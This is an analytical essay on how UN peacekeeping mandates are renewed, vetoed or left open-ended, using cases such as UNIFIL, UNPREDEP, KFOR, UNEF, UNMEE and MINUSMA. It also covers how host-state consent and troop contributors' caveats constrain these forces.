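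France's first draft extended UNIFIL's mandate for a year and stated an "intention" to work towards withdrawal, but only after Lebanon's government controlled all its territory and the parties had reached a political settlement. The United States demanded a final twelve-month mandate, with the troops gone by the end of it. France kept its conditions in the next draft and added a strategic review, with the aim of starting the withdrawal by 31 August 2026. The United States objected under the silence procedure on 22 August. In the version that passed, France dropped the conditions and the review and accepted that UNIFIL would operate until 31 December 2026 and then have a year to leave.

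The Council adopted this text unanimously as Resolution 2790, three days before the old mandate ran out, but several members expressed reservations after the vote. According to the UN's meeting record, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025), China's delegate blamed "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member". Britain regretted that the Council had decided without an evidence-based assessment of the effects of withdrawal, and Greece would have preferred to tie the ending to conditions. Pakistan pointed out that Lebanon had not asked the force to leave.

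### What happens if nobody agrees

These governments voted for a resolution they disliked because the alternative was worse. Political scientists call the outcome of a failed vote the reversion point. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978, in a model of votes on public spending, that the worse the reversion point is for voters, the further a proposal can be from what they want and still pass.

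Security Council Report's *UN Peace Operations at a Crossroads* (2026) recounts that the United States had signalled it would veto any text without an end date. Suppose France most wanted an ordinary one-year renewal, but preferred a final sixteen months to an immediate end. The veto threat left it only the last two options. If the mandate had continued automatically, France could have avoided an end date by rejecting every American proposal, and the United States would have had to offer something in return for one. The United States probably did not want thousands of peacekeepers to lose their mandate overnight either, which may explain why it conceded a longer final term than it had first offered.

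In Macedonia the bargaining failed. The UN Preventive Deployment Force (UNPREDEP) patrolled the country's borders to deter fighting from spreading there, especially from Kosovo. It had an authorised strength of 1,050 troops, and its six-month term ended on 28 February 1999, according to a United Nations (1999) report. The Washington Times (2001) reported that the next extension was supposed to be routine. Then Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, even though China had warned that it might veto the extension.

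On 25 February, thirteen Security Council members voted to extend the force for another six months, Russia abstained and China voted against. China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, argued that Macedonia was at peace and that peacekeeping operations "should not be open-ended" (IPS, 1999). Winfield's Associated Press report, *China Vetoes* (1999), described China's vote as retaliation over Taiwan. Macedonia's government told the Council that the force was doing exemplary work and that a new Balkan war was possible, according to the United Nations' *UNPREDEP Recent Developments* (1999).

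The mandate and its funding ended three days later. According to a United Nations (1999) summary of the mission's finances, the UN had planned to charge its members $4.1 million a month from March only if the Council extended the mandate. Within a month of the veto, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia and large numbers of refugees were fleeing from Kosovo into Macedonia. Ethnic Albanian rebels fought the Macedonian army in 2001. A thousand lightly armed peacekeepers might not have prevented that fighting, and NATO soldiers already in the country did not. Still, nobody on the Council had shown that the force was useless or that the danger had passed.

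Ten years later Russia closed the UN Observer Mission in Georgia (UNOMIG), whose 130 or so unarmed military observers monitored a ceasefire between Georgia and the breakaway region of Abkhazia. Russia had fought a war with Georgia in August 2008 and then recognised Abkhazia as an independent state. Western members proposed a two-week extension to allow more time for talks, but their draft referred to an earlier resolution that affirmed Georgia's territorial integrity. On 15 June 2009 ten members voted for the extension, four abstained and Russia vetoed it, so the mandate expired that night. The European Union's monitors, who had arrived after the war, have not been able to patrol inside Abkhazia, so nobody took over the UN's work there.

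Russia's objection concerned the conflict itself, because a mission that treated Abkhazia as Georgian contradicted Russia's new policy. China was punishing Macedonia for something unrelated to the border patrols. Either kind of dispute can end an expiring mandate just as easily, since a permanent member does not have to show that it has a good reason for its veto.

### Lebanon after the final renewal

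A date set sixteen months ahead is easier to manage than a sudden lapse, because the troops can pack and the host can prepare, but much can change in that time. When the Council adopted Resolution 2790, Israel held five positions in southern Lebanon, and the US delegate argued that Lebanon now had room to take more responsibility for its own security. In March 2026 Israel invaded again after Hezbollah resumed its rocket attacks. The end date was still unchanged in November, when Israel held a strip about ten kilometres deep, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026).

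From January 2027 the remaining peacekeepers may guard UN staff and sites, rescue UN personnel and aid workers in danger, and help protect civilians within their capacities. The resolution gives them no authority to keep monitoring the ceasefire across the south. Libnanews reports that UN planners expect most of the soldiers to go home by 30 June 2027. One planning scenario kept 1,037 military personnel and 464 civilians for the final stages of withdrawal and closure.

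In November the Council reaffirmed its support for UNIFIL but named no successor (Kossaify, 2026, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*). France then proposed that the departing troops continue to monitor the ceasefire, clear mines and pass messages between the Lebanese and Israeli armies. A UN diplomat quoted in The National's *France proposes plan to keep peacekeepers in Lebanon* (2026) said the United States had ruled out any extension of the mandate and any financial implications. France therefore presented the work as part of the withdrawal.

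This was still too much for Washington, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تعترض بشدة على المقترحات الفرنسية لـ«اليونيفيل»*. A State Department spokesman told the newspaper that both Israel and Lebanon must approve any body that verifies the new arrangements. Israel does not want any UN troops on its border. In early December the Council was still negotiating. France needed nine votes and no veto for every task it hoped to save, while the United States could get most of what it wanted by doing nothing.

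### Mandates with no end date

The NATO-led Kosovo Force (KFOR) has the opposite rule. After an initial twelve months, it was to continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The Council authorised it in Resolution 1244 on 10 June 1999, fifteen weeks after China ended UNPREDEP in neighbouring Macedonia. Russia voted in favour and China abstained. KFOR comes closer to an enforcement force than the other missions here, since its tasks included enforcing the ceasefire where necessary and disarming the Kosovo Liberation Army, the ethnic Albanian guerrilla movement.

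The Council can end KFOR's mandate only by adopting a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto to keep the force in place. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the "reverse veto" in 1993, when writing about sanctions that the Council could not lift because one permanent member wanted to keep them. The snapback rule in the Iran nuclear deal worked in a similar way.

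KFOR has since outlived the agreement behind it. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the United States and most EU members recognised it, while Russia, China and Serbia refused. Both sides could leave Resolution 1244 in place because it did not require yearly renewal. Yearly votes would have given Russia repeated chances to demand concessions over Kosovo's status. Russia also had a reason to keep the resolution, because it reaffirms the territorial integrity of the Yugoslav state that Serbia succeeded.

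NATO's force in Kosovo, KFOR, shrank despite its open-ended mandate. It began with about 50,000 troops and now has around a tenth of that number. Its contributors withdrew troops as the danger fell and they needed soldiers for other wars, then sent reinforcements when violence returned in 2023. Neither decision required a Security Council vote.

Bosnia has a similar force, whose mandate the UN Security Council votes on each year. The European Union's military mission, EUFOR Althea, took over from a NATO-led force in 2004 to keep the peace that the 1995 Dayton agreement established. On 30 October 2026 the Security Council voted unanimously to renew the authorisation of the mission and of a NATO presence in Bosnia for twelve months, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026).

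Russia has used these renewals to bargain over the office of the High Representative, which it wants to close. The High Representative is the international official who oversees the Dayton agreement and can impose laws in Bosnia. In 2021 Russia agreed to renew EUFOR only after the drafters removed every mention of that office. Russia and China questioned the office again at the October 2026 meeting, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. Mondo's *SB UN o BiH* reported that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, supported the renewal but said he expected the mission to stay within strictly agreed limits.

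EUFOR has still kept its mandate through 22 renewals. Russia may prefer a small EU force to whatever Western governments would organise if it vetoed a renewal. EUFOR and KFOR both still exist, so it is easy to overrate how much KFOR's better legal protection helps it survive. That protection matters more for bargaining, because Russia can demand concessions every autumn in return for renewing EUFOR's mandate and has no such opportunity with KFOR.

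### The odds of surviving repeated votes

Repeated votes can put a force at risk even when each one is likely to pass. If each renewal has the same probability p of failing and the votes are independent, a force survives n renewals with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, its chance of surviving ten yearly renewals is about 35%. If the Council votes every six months instead, the force needs twenty renewals over the same ten years, and its chance falls to about 12%.

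| Chance that each renewal fails | Survives ten yearly renewals | Survives twenty half-yearly renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

The last column depends on the assumption that each vote carries the same risk, however close together the votes are. This makes sense if every vote gives a member with an unrelated grievance another chance to block renewal. But the risk may instead come from events such as wars, elections and diplomatic ruptures, which do not become more frequent because the Council votes more often. If those events produce a 10% risk each year, each half-yearly vote carries a risk of about 5%, and the force's chance of surviving ten years returns to 35%.

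A constant 10% risk of ending at each renewal is also unrealistic. At that rate, EUFOR would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of passing its 22 renewals, and UNIFIL about a half-percent chance of passing its more than fifty. The real risk must have been much lower for most of their history. In Macedonia it jumped within weeks when the government recognised Taiwan, and in Georgia after the 2008 war. A model with long quiet periods and occasional crises would fit these missions better.

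Renewal votes are also not independent of one another. A government that opposes a mission this year will probably oppose it next year, and one that has supported it for a decade will probably continue. Suppose half of all forces face no risk of a blocked renewal and the other half face a 20% risk each year. The average risk in the first year is 10%, but about 55% of the forces survive ten years, because the safe half all do. Knowing which half a force belongs to therefore helps predict its survival far more than knowing the average risk.

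A policy change by one member can affect several missions at once. In 2025 and early 2026 the United States pressed to close the missions in Lebanon and Hodeidah, a port in Yemen, and helped to put the mission in Western Sahara under strategic review. If eight missions each faced an independent 10% risk of closure in a round of renewals, the chance that all would survive would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. If all eight depended on the same decision in Washington, that chance would rise to 90%, but the chance of losing all eight would be 10%.

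The formula also allows only two outcomes, renewal and failure. It counts UNIFIL's last renewal as a success, and would do the same for a resolution that halved a force or removed its most important task.

### Smaller ceilings, shorter terms and fewer tasks

On 12 November 2026 the Council unanimously renewed MINUSCA, the UN mission in the Central African Republic, until 15 November 2027. Resolution 2836 lowered the ceiling on military personnel by 2,046, to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026). Xinhua also reports cuts of 734 police and 68 corrections officers, but allAfrica's *Centrafrique* (2026), a UN News report, describes the police and corrections ceilings as unchanged.

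The vote did not force any soldiers to leave, because MINUSCA had only about 10,000 troops in the country, some 2,000 below even the lower ceiling. The cut mattered mainly for the future, since the mission now needs another resolution to return to its old size. A ceiling is therefore a poor measure of what a mission can do, and lowering it may only confirm losses already caused by funding shortfalls or contributors' decisions.

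There was a reasonable case for a smaller mission, since eleven of the fourteen armed groups that signed a 2019 peace agreement had disbanded. But on 30 June fighters took Am Dafock, a town on the border with Sudan, in an attack that killed 29 people. About 17,500 residents fled to the area around a MINUSCA base, which also came under attack. The Council asked the mission to hand over selected tasks gradually, as conditions allow. It set no date for a final departure (Agence Afrique, 2026). Central African officials welcomed the renewal. Liberia's ambassador, who also spoke for Congo and Somalia, warned that national institutions would need money to take over the work, Africanews reported.

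The Council can also shorten the term. In January 2026 it renewed the Hodeidah mission for the last time, for about two months, and it gave the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti six months. Short terms take up much of the staff's attention, since they begin preparing for the next negotiation soon after the last one. Short terms also make it harder to hire people or sign contracts for aircraft.

Benchmarks, the conditions that the Council sets for a future renewal, can weaken a mission less visibly. In November 2025 the Council made renewal of the UN force in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, depend on progress by the two governments. Sudan was at war and South Sudan was close to it, so the peacekeepers could lose their mandate because of failures they had no power to correct. A benchmark based on the force's own work, such as how many patrols it completed, would be fairer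 but a poorer measure of whether the area was at peace.

### The case for and against expiry dates

Governments have good reason to put an end date on a force, because without one the Council may leave a mission in place long after its purpose has gone. The UN's civilian mission in Kosovo, which Resolution 1244 also created, governed the territory but lost most of that role after independence. The United States has called for its closure, but Russia can veto any resolution that would end it. Israel's ambassador made a similar complaint about UNIFIL in 2025, noting that an "interim" force had been on the border for 47 years.

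An expiry date can also make a force possible. A government that doubts an operation may abstain if it knows it will have another vote in a year. Contributors can tell their parliaments that they are not committing to an endless war, which probably mattered when the Council created the Brigade for a single year. The date may reassure voters more than it constrains contributors, who can recall their soldiers at any time.

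Renewal votes are a weaker check on missions than the accountability argument suggests. A renewal should make the Council examine whether a mission works, using the Secretary-General's reports. In Lebanon, though, the strategic review was dropped from the draft because it stood in the way of a fixed date. China ended UNPREDEP against the Secretary-General's advice. According to Security Council Report, reviews and benchmarks have informed some of the Council's decisions, but members have made others on political grounds.

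A known departure date also helps the people the force is supposed to restrain. A militia leader who expects the troops to leave in December can hide his weapons and wait. He gains less from waiting if the troops' departure depends on his disarming, provided the Council holds to that condition. France's first draft on Lebanon was based on this reasoning. The objection is that if withdrawal requires Hezbollah to disarm and Israel to leave, either can keep the peacekeepers there indefinitely by refusing.

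The case for an open-ended mandate is stronger than the Council's usual practice implies if an enforcement force has to outlast a quarrel among its sponsors. An expiring mandate lets any permanent member end the force by vetoing renewal over any dispute, including one about Taiwan. But under an open-ended mandate, one permanent member can veto termination and keep a failed force in place, with authority to shoot, against the wishes of everyone else. For sanctions, Caron suggested reducing that danger by writing an easier voting rule for termination into the original resolution. A force's mandate could similarly continue unless, say, eleven of the fifteen members vote to end it, with no veto. The permanent members would have to give up their vetoes over termination in advance, while they still agreed about the force.

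## Host-state consent: what happens when the host government turns against the force

Even a force with an open-ended mandate operates on another state's territory. In December 2007, Eritrea's government stopped fuel deliveries to the UN peacekeepers on its border with Ethiopia. The peacekeepers left the border within about three months, while their mandate was still valid.

### What Chapter VII does not supply

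The UN Charter forbids the organisation to intervene in a state's domestic affairs but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a force can legally operate without the host's consent. In practice, it needs the government to open ports, roads and airspace, provide land for its base, issue visas to its staff and let its fuel through. It also needs interpreters, police who can take over its prisoners, and people who know where the militia was last night.

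A status of forces agreement sets out what the host owes a mission, including freedom of movement and immunity from local courts. Most recent mandates apply a 1990 UN template until the two sides sign their own version. Sebastián and Gorur point out in *U.N. Peacekeeping & Host-State Consent* (2018), a study for the Stimson Center in Washington, that these agreements offer no remedy when a government breaks them. In March 2017, Sudan had 292 UN visa requests pending and 182 UN shipments stuck at customs, some of which had waited a year, even though the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, in western Sudan, had Chapter VII powers throughout.

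A large enough force can operate without the host government's willing consent. US Marines secured Mogadishu's port and airport in December 1992, when Somalia had no functioning government to give consent. KFOR entered Kosovo after eleven weeks of NATO bombing forced Yugoslavia to agree. In Libya in 2011, states acting with the Council's authorisation launched air attacks on Muammar Gaddafi's forces from ships and foreign bases, and the Council ruled out an occupation force. All three operations relied on American military power, and the Brigade in Congo had nothing comparable.

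### Three things a government can agree to

Sebastián and Gorur divide consent into three elements: the government acquiesces to the mission's presence, accepts its mandate, and commits itself to the political process the mission supports, usually a peace agreement. They call consent strong if all three are present, weak if the government accepts the mission's presence but perhaps not the rest, and compromised if all three are in doubt.

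Laurent Gbagbo, president of Côte d'Ivoire from 2000, gave weak consent. He valued UN and French troops as a buffer against rebels in the north but saw the peace agreement they had come to support as an affront to his authority. Sudan's consent to the Darfur mission was compromised. The government accepted the mission under heavy pressure, insisted on African troops and rejected better-equipped Norwegians. Compromised consent can do more harm than a refusal, because officials let the mission carry out only the tasks that suit the government. An abusive government then gets the benefit of a UN presence without the scrutiny.

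The categories can be hard to apply. UN staff in South Sudan sometimes could not tell whether a roadblock was government policy or the work of a local commander collecting bribes. A later Stimson Center report added acceptance by the population and the other parties to the conflict to the earlier definition. For an enforcement force, the second element probably causes the most trouble, since a government can welcome foreign soldiers and still object to whom they fight.

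### Egypt and UNEF, May 1967

The UN Emergency Force (UNEF) went to Egypt after Israel, Britain and France invaded in 1956. By May 1967 it had 3,378 troops, all on the Egyptian side of the armistice line because Israel refused to host them. They had no authority to keep the Egyptian army away from the line. Egypt had voluntarily kept its soldiers out of the buffer zone for ten years.

On the evening of 16 May an Egyptian brigadier handed the force's commander, the Indian general Indar Jit Rikhye, a letter asking him to withdraw his troops from the border posts. The brigadier said Egypt needed two positions that night, including Sharm el Sheikh, which overlooks the strait leading to Israel's southern port. Rikhye replied that he took orders only from the UN Secretary-General, U Thant. This account comes from U Thant's own report, issued after the war that followed (United Nations, 1967). He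 wrote it partly to defend himself, but he gave the time of almost every event.

U Thant met Egypt's ambassador in New York that evening. He said Egypt was entitled to withdraw its consent, but the government had to send the request to him. He also said he would treat a request for partial or temporary withdrawal as a request for UNEF to leave altogether, because he would not ask peacekeepers to stand aside so that the two sides could fight.

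Egyptian troops began taking over UN positions in Sinai before Egypt formally asked for the force to withdraw. On 17 May they occupied an observation post, leaving two camps of Yugoslav peacekeepers behind Egyptian lines. The next day they forced sentries out of other posts and demanded that the camp at Sharm el Sheikh hand over its positions, giving it fifteen minutes to respond. The formal request reached U Thant at noon that day. At five o'clock he met the Advisory Committee, a group of states that the General Assembly had set up to oversee the force, and at about seven he told Egypt that he would comply.

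U Thant had also looked for alternatives to withdrawing UNEF. He suggested moving the force to the Israeli side, which Israel's ambassador called entirely unacceptable. He wanted to appeal to President Gamal Abdel Nasser, but Egypt's foreign minister warned that Nasser would sternly refuse. U Thant flew to Cairo on 22 May and learned on the way that Nasser was closing the Strait of Tiran to Israel. When war broke out on 5 June, most of the peacekeepers were still waiting for transport, and fifteen of them died.

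The legal dispute was over whether Egypt could end UNEF by itself. In 1956 Egypt had declared that in decisions about the force it would be guided "in good faith" by the Assembly's resolution, and the UN had said it was willing to keep the force there until its task was complete. The Assembly approved this exchange. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists, among the published papers, an August 1957 memorandum in which Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, described his talks with Egypt. According to JTA's *U.N. Secretary-General Takes Issue with Eban on Withdrawal of U.N.E.F*, Hammarskjöld understood the agreement to mean that an Egyptian request for withdrawal would have to go to the Assembly. U Thant called this "a purely private" understanding that bound neither him nor Egypt. He argued that no official UN document limited Egypt's right to withdraw its consent, and that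 the Advisory Committee could have asked for an Assembly meeting but had not.

Hammarskjöld's interpretation fits the 1956 text better, because a promise of good faith means little if one side can cancel the arrangement overnight. But following it would have secured only a debate. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied 1,557 of the 3,378 troops, had made clear that they would withdraw their contingents. U Thant also judged that the UN could not have supplied the remaining troops. A debate might have given diplomacy a few more days, though Egyptian soldiers already held several of the posts.

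Some critics object more to U Thant's all-or-nothing reply on 16 May, which gave Nasser no way to ask for a limited redeployment. The brigadier's demand for Sharm el Sheikh that night weakens this objection, because losing that position was the most likely to lead to war.

### Eritrea and the fuel supply, 2007 to 2008

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000. The UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE) then monitored a 25-kilometre-wide security zone inside Eritrea. Both governments had promised to accept a boundary commission's ruling as final. In 2002 the commission awarded Badme, the town where the war had started, to Eritrea, and Ethiopia refused to comply. Eritrea's government grew angry that the UN was policing Eritrean land while Ethiopian troops stayed where they were, and in 2005 it banned UN helicopter flights.

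Eritrea stopped fuel deliveries to the UN mission on 1 December 2007. UN News' *With fuel stocks restricted, UN mission prepares to relocate from Eritrea* reported that the mission's more remote posts depended on generators to run their radios and preserve food and medical supplies. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appealed to President Isaias Afwerki on 21 January 2008 as a last resort, but his *Letter dated 1 February 2008 from the Secretary-General* (2008) said the appeal had failed. The Security Council demanded that Eritrea resume deliveries or let the mission import its own fuel. According to the Sudan Tribune's *UN chief says Eritrea obstructs principles of peacekeeping*, Eritrea repeatedly promised to resolve what it called a "technical matter" but did nothing.

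Ban set a deadline of 6 February and then began moving the mission out. The peacekeepers had already left the security zone when Eritrea's ambassador wrote to ask the Council to formally end the mandate. On 30 July the Council voted unanimously to end the mission the next day. Belgium's ambassador, Jan Grauls, said the mission was ending because its mandate had become impossible to carry out (United Nations, 2008). The UN had offered to leave a few military observers or a liaison office in Ethiopia, or to appoint an envoy based in New York, but both governments rejected all three options.

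Ethiopia and Eritrea had each withdrawn a different element of consent. Ethiopia tolerated the peacekeepers but rejected the boundary ruling, and with it the political process they were there to support. Eritrea wanted the ruling carried out and saw no use for a mission that could not do it. A force with authority to remove Ethiopian troops might have kept Eritrea's consent, but it would have had to fight Ethiopia. Ban feared that war would resume once the peacekeepers left, but the stalemate continued, with occasional clashes, until the two governments made peace in 2018.

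### Mali, 2020 to 2023

MINUSMA, the UN's stabilisation mission in Mali, deployed in 2013 after jihadist and separatist rebels seized the north. In August 2020 army officers overthrew the president. The new rulers ended defence cooperation with France and brought in the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company.

The government increasingly restricted the mission. In January 2022 it tightened its clearance rules for UN flights and often refused permission, especially for surveillance drones. In July it stopped troop rotations for a month and expelled the mission's spokesman. It also kept UN investigators out of the village of Moura, where Malian soldiers and foreign fighters had killed hundreds of people in March 2022. The investigators relied on interviews and satellite images instead, and in May 2023 they reported at least 500 deaths.

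The government also wanted a different kind of mission. The army pressed the peacekeepers to fight terrorist groups, the Taipei Times reported, although they had no counter-terrorism mandate. The disagreement predated the coup. In 2018 Sebastián and Gorur wrote that Mali's previous government had asked the mission to be its partner against the rebels and that the mission had refused. By 2022 the new government had found another partner to do the fighting.

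On 16 June 2023 Malian foreign minister Abdoulaye Diop told the Security Council that MINUSMA, the UN mission in Mali, had failed and must leave without delay. Secretary-General Guterres had just proposed renewing it with fewer tasks. Two weeks later the Council voted unanimously to close it, according to AFP's *Under pressure from Mali junta, UN ends peacekeeping mission* (2023). AFP reported that the mission had 13,000 troops and police, cost $1.2 billion a year and had lost 174 peacekeepers. The Council had given MINUSMA Chapter VII powers, but the Stimson Center found that even the mission's strongest supporters on the Council felt obliged to accept Mali's request.

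Security Council members argued mainly about the timetable. Mali, with Russia's support, wanted the fastest possible exit, while other governments thought even six months was too rushed. The Council gave the troops until the end of the year to leave and let them protect nearby civilians from imminent threats until the end of September. The American delegate voted for the resolution but regretted Mali's decision. Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, accepted that Mali could choose its partners but warned that Wagner was not the answer, according to The Business Standard's *UN Security Council ends Mali peacekeeping mission*.

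Russia could have vetoed any attempt in the UN Security Council to keep the mission in Mali against the government's wishes. Julie Gregory, a researcher at the Stimson Center, told the Taipei Times that some host governments were using the Council's divisions as leverage.

A mission can sometimes stay after a president orders it out. Gbagbo told the UN to leave Côte d'Ivoire in December 2010, after refusing to accept his election defeat. The UN stayed because it recognised the winner, Alassane Ouattara, as the lawful president, and Ouattara wanted the mission to stay. Mali had no rival government whose consent the UN could rely on.

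### Fighting beside the government

None of these three missions had the Brigade's authority to attack, and a force that attacks needs more from its host. It has to find the enemy, and somebody has to police an area after the force drives a militia out. That usually means working with the host's army. Sebastián and Gorur warn that a mission loses its claim to impartiality when it helps a government extend its control, as the missions in Mali, Congo and the Central African Republic did. Rebels then treat the peacekeepers as enemies, and civilians whom the army has abused have little reason to trust them.

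The partnership also gives the government power over the force's operations. It chooses which units and generals take part, and it can withdraw from the partnership if the UN objects, as Congo's government did in 2015. It can also threaten to expel the mission. Senior UN staff in Kinshasa worried that publicly criticizing President Kabila would lead him to withdraw his consent, and one official told Sebastián and Gorur that MONUSCO had developed a "service provider syndrome" and gradually given up its strategic role. In 2013, before civil war began in South Sudan that December, the UN mission there wanted to protect its relationship with President Salva Kiir, so it did not strongly oppose him when he dismissed elected governors.

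Some defenders of fighting alongside the state deny that it breaks the UN's rules. UN doctrine distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, so peacekeepers may act against whoever violates a peace agreement, much as a referee penalises a foul. A militia that massacres villagers has no claim to the same treatment as the government trying to stop it. There is also a practical case, since without the Congolese infantry the Brigade would have had to take the hills near Goma from M23 and hold them alone in 2013. In April 2011 UN and French helicopters destroyed heavy weapons belonging to Gbagbo's forces. Ouattara's fighters captured Gbagbo a week later, and the UN mission stayed with the new government's consent until 2017.

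A force can also lose its host's consent by staying out of the fighting. President Idriss Déby of Chad expected a UN mission to shield him from rebels. When it did nothing about rebel attacks in 2008 and 2009, relations worsened and he asked it to leave. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told the Taipei Times that some African governments think the UN spends too much time on human rights and too little "killing off troublesome insurgents".

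An offensive force has a strong practical reason to work with the local army, because without it the force would need far more troops than UN contributors usually offer. But the partnership works only while the government and the Security Council want to defeat the same enemy, as they did with M23 in 2013. A force keeps any independence only if it can refuse a joint operation and carry on alone, and if its contributors are willing to let it.

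How much a government will tolerate from a force also depends on whether the government has other protectors. Déby lost interest in the UN mission in Chad as his position against the rebels improved. Congo's government stopped pressing for MONUSCO's departure when M23 advanced. The Central African Republic is a partial exception, since it has hosted Wagner fighters for years and still wants its UN mission.

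### Remedies and their record

The 2015 high-level panel on peace operations proposed a compact between the UN and each host. Sebastián and Gorur want the Security Council and the government to sign a compact before the troops deploy, if possible. It would set out what each side will do and which reforms they agree on. The Stimson Center later suggested a memorandum of understanding that would also state how long the mission should last. The Central African Republic tried a version after its mission had deployed, with donors as co-signatories, but it was delayed because the government lacked capacity, there were many armed groups to negotiate with, and the Council took little part.

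Egypt's good-faith declaration of 1956 was an early compact, and it is a discouraging precedent. It was in writing, and the General Assembly had approved it. U Thant reminded Egypt of it on 17 May 1967, and the next day Egypt asked the UN force to leave. A compact can prevent misunderstandings, but Egypt already understood what it had promised.

Joint pressure from Council members has had mixed results. Council ambassadors flew to South Sudan in September 2016 to demand that it accept 4,000 more troops. Kiir signed a statement agreeing but later went back on it, and deployment began only in August 2017. Some observers blamed the Council for failing to follow up. Pressure worked better in Sudan, where the United States offered in January 2017 to lift sanctions within six months if the government met several conditions, including better humanitarian access. UN officials told Sebastián and Gorur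 that relations improved and that peacekeepers reached areas the government had closed to them. One official added that the lives of displaced people had not improved.

MONUSCO also made progress on child soldiers in the Congolese army while it was not conducting joint operations with the army, because the government wanted the United States to remove Congo from a list of countries that used child soldiers. In both cases outsiders could offer something the government wanted. The Council made no comparable offer to Eritrea when it demanded that Eritrea restore the fuel supply.

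Early warning is the easiest remedy. Sebastián and Gorur recommend that missions record every breach of the status of forces agreement and report them to headquarters each month. The Stimson Center wants guidance on which kinds of obstruction should go straight to the Council. Some missions already keep such records, and the one in South Sudan recorded 450 breaches in nine months of 2015. Local measures have also had some success. In the Central African Republic, weekly meetings between UN and national commanders prevented many obstructions, according to one UN official. In South Sudan, mentors taught patrols how to negotiate at checkpoints and when to refer a dispute to army headquarters, and the patrols reached areas that peacekeepers had not visited since 2013.

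These measures help when the obstacle is a suspicious colonel or a confused order, but they have worked less well when a president has decided that the force should leave. The Council knew for two months that UNMEE's fuel was running out, and watched Mali restrict MINUSMA's flights for more than a year before Diop asked for the mission's withdrawal.

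## Troops: how contributing governments keep control of their soldiers

In July 1993 the UN asked Italy to recall General Bruno Loi, who commanded the Italian soldiers in the UN force in Somalia, because he was checking his orders with Rome before he carried them out. Italy refused. Loi's soldiers served under a UN force commander, but the UN could neither dismiss nor punish Loi. A government that lends troops can obstruct a force with a telephone call, while a host government usually has to do so openly, at a checkpoint or a customs shed.

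### Two chains of command

When a government lends a battalion to the UN, the two sides sign a memorandum of understanding that lists the soldiers, the equipment and what the UN will reimburse. The government hands over operational authority, which lets the force commander decide where the battalion goes and what it does within the mandate. The government still pays and promotes the soldiers, it alone can prosecute them for crimes, and it can bring them home. A contingent's senior officer therefore answers to both the force commander and his own government, on which his career depends.

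Suppose the force commander orders a battalion to clear a militia out of a valley at dawn the next day. That evening, the battalion's colonel calls his defence ministry. The ministry may approve, or it may cite a declared caveat, such as a ban on operating more than fifty kilometres from base. It may also invoke a caveat it never declared, or tell the colonel to accept the order and arrive late. If it is alarmed enough, it may begin to recall the battalion. The force commander can complain to UN headquarters, which can complain to the contributing government, but this won't get troops into the valley by morning.

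A commander can plan around a declared caveat by giving the task to someone else, but he discovers an undeclared one only when he gives the order. The difficulty grows when an operation needs several contingents at once. If the infantry, helicopters and field hospital come from three countries, and each government approves four requests in five, the operation goes ahead only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). That assumes the governments decide independently, but one refusal probably makes it easier for the others to refuse.

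Caveats also affect how contingents work together. The International Peace Institute's *Peacekeeping in Nonpermissive Environments* (2023) reports that some contributors will not share their equipment with other contingents, and that some are uneasy about the widespread use of surveillance drones. Rich countries keep the same kind of control. In *Balancing Risk* (2024), Werner, an American officer who spent three years commanding all US military personnel assigned to UN peacekeeping, writes that the United States and the UN tolerate vastly different levels of risk.

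### How often peacekeepers used force

The fullest evidence on dual command comes from *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), a study by the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits and evaluates the UN from within. OIOS studied eight missions with orders to protect civilians. It sent each a questionnaire and conducted 170 interviews, including with contributing governments, host governments and all five permanent members of the Security Council.

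OIOS also counted 507 incidents involving attacks on civilians in the Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013. The missions reported an immediate response, whether political or military, to 101 of them, or 20 per cent. The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei, 26 per cent in Congo and below 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan. The missions did not report responding during any of the ten deadliest attacks, each of which killed 100 people or more.

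The 20 per cent figure does not measure disobedience, because in most of the incidents no peacekeepers were at the scene or reached it in time, and a mission may have taken action that the Secretary-General's reports left out. The cases where troops were present are better evidence of their willingness to fight, and in those cases they almost never used force. Only four missions told OIOS that they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three that they had ever fired to kill.

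Interviewees at every level described written and unwritten caveats that in effect ruled out force. They said commanders in the field routinely asked their capitals how to respond to orders and followed that advice even when it contradicted the force commander, which several commanders confirmed. Yet the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) knew of no case in which a mission had reported a refusal to follow orders, either to the Security Council or in its routine reports to headquarters. Mission officers reportedly preferred to keep "harmonious relations" with the contingents.

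The two UN departments that ran peacekeeping objected to the study. They complained that it defined force so narrowly that it excluded evacuating civilians or securing an area, and that it neglected the host governments' duty to protect their own people. They also wrote that problems of command and control were "exceedingly rare". The draft had recommended that headquarters regularly report refusals to the Council, but in the final version the Secretary-General "may consider" informing the Council if the problem is systemic or material.

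The complaint about definitions is fair, since a patrol that escorts villagers to safety may do more good than one that opens fire. The claim that refusals are rare is weaker, because if missions did not report them, headquarters would have thought them rare however common they were. Interviews cannot establish how often contingents refuse either, so the frequency is unknown.

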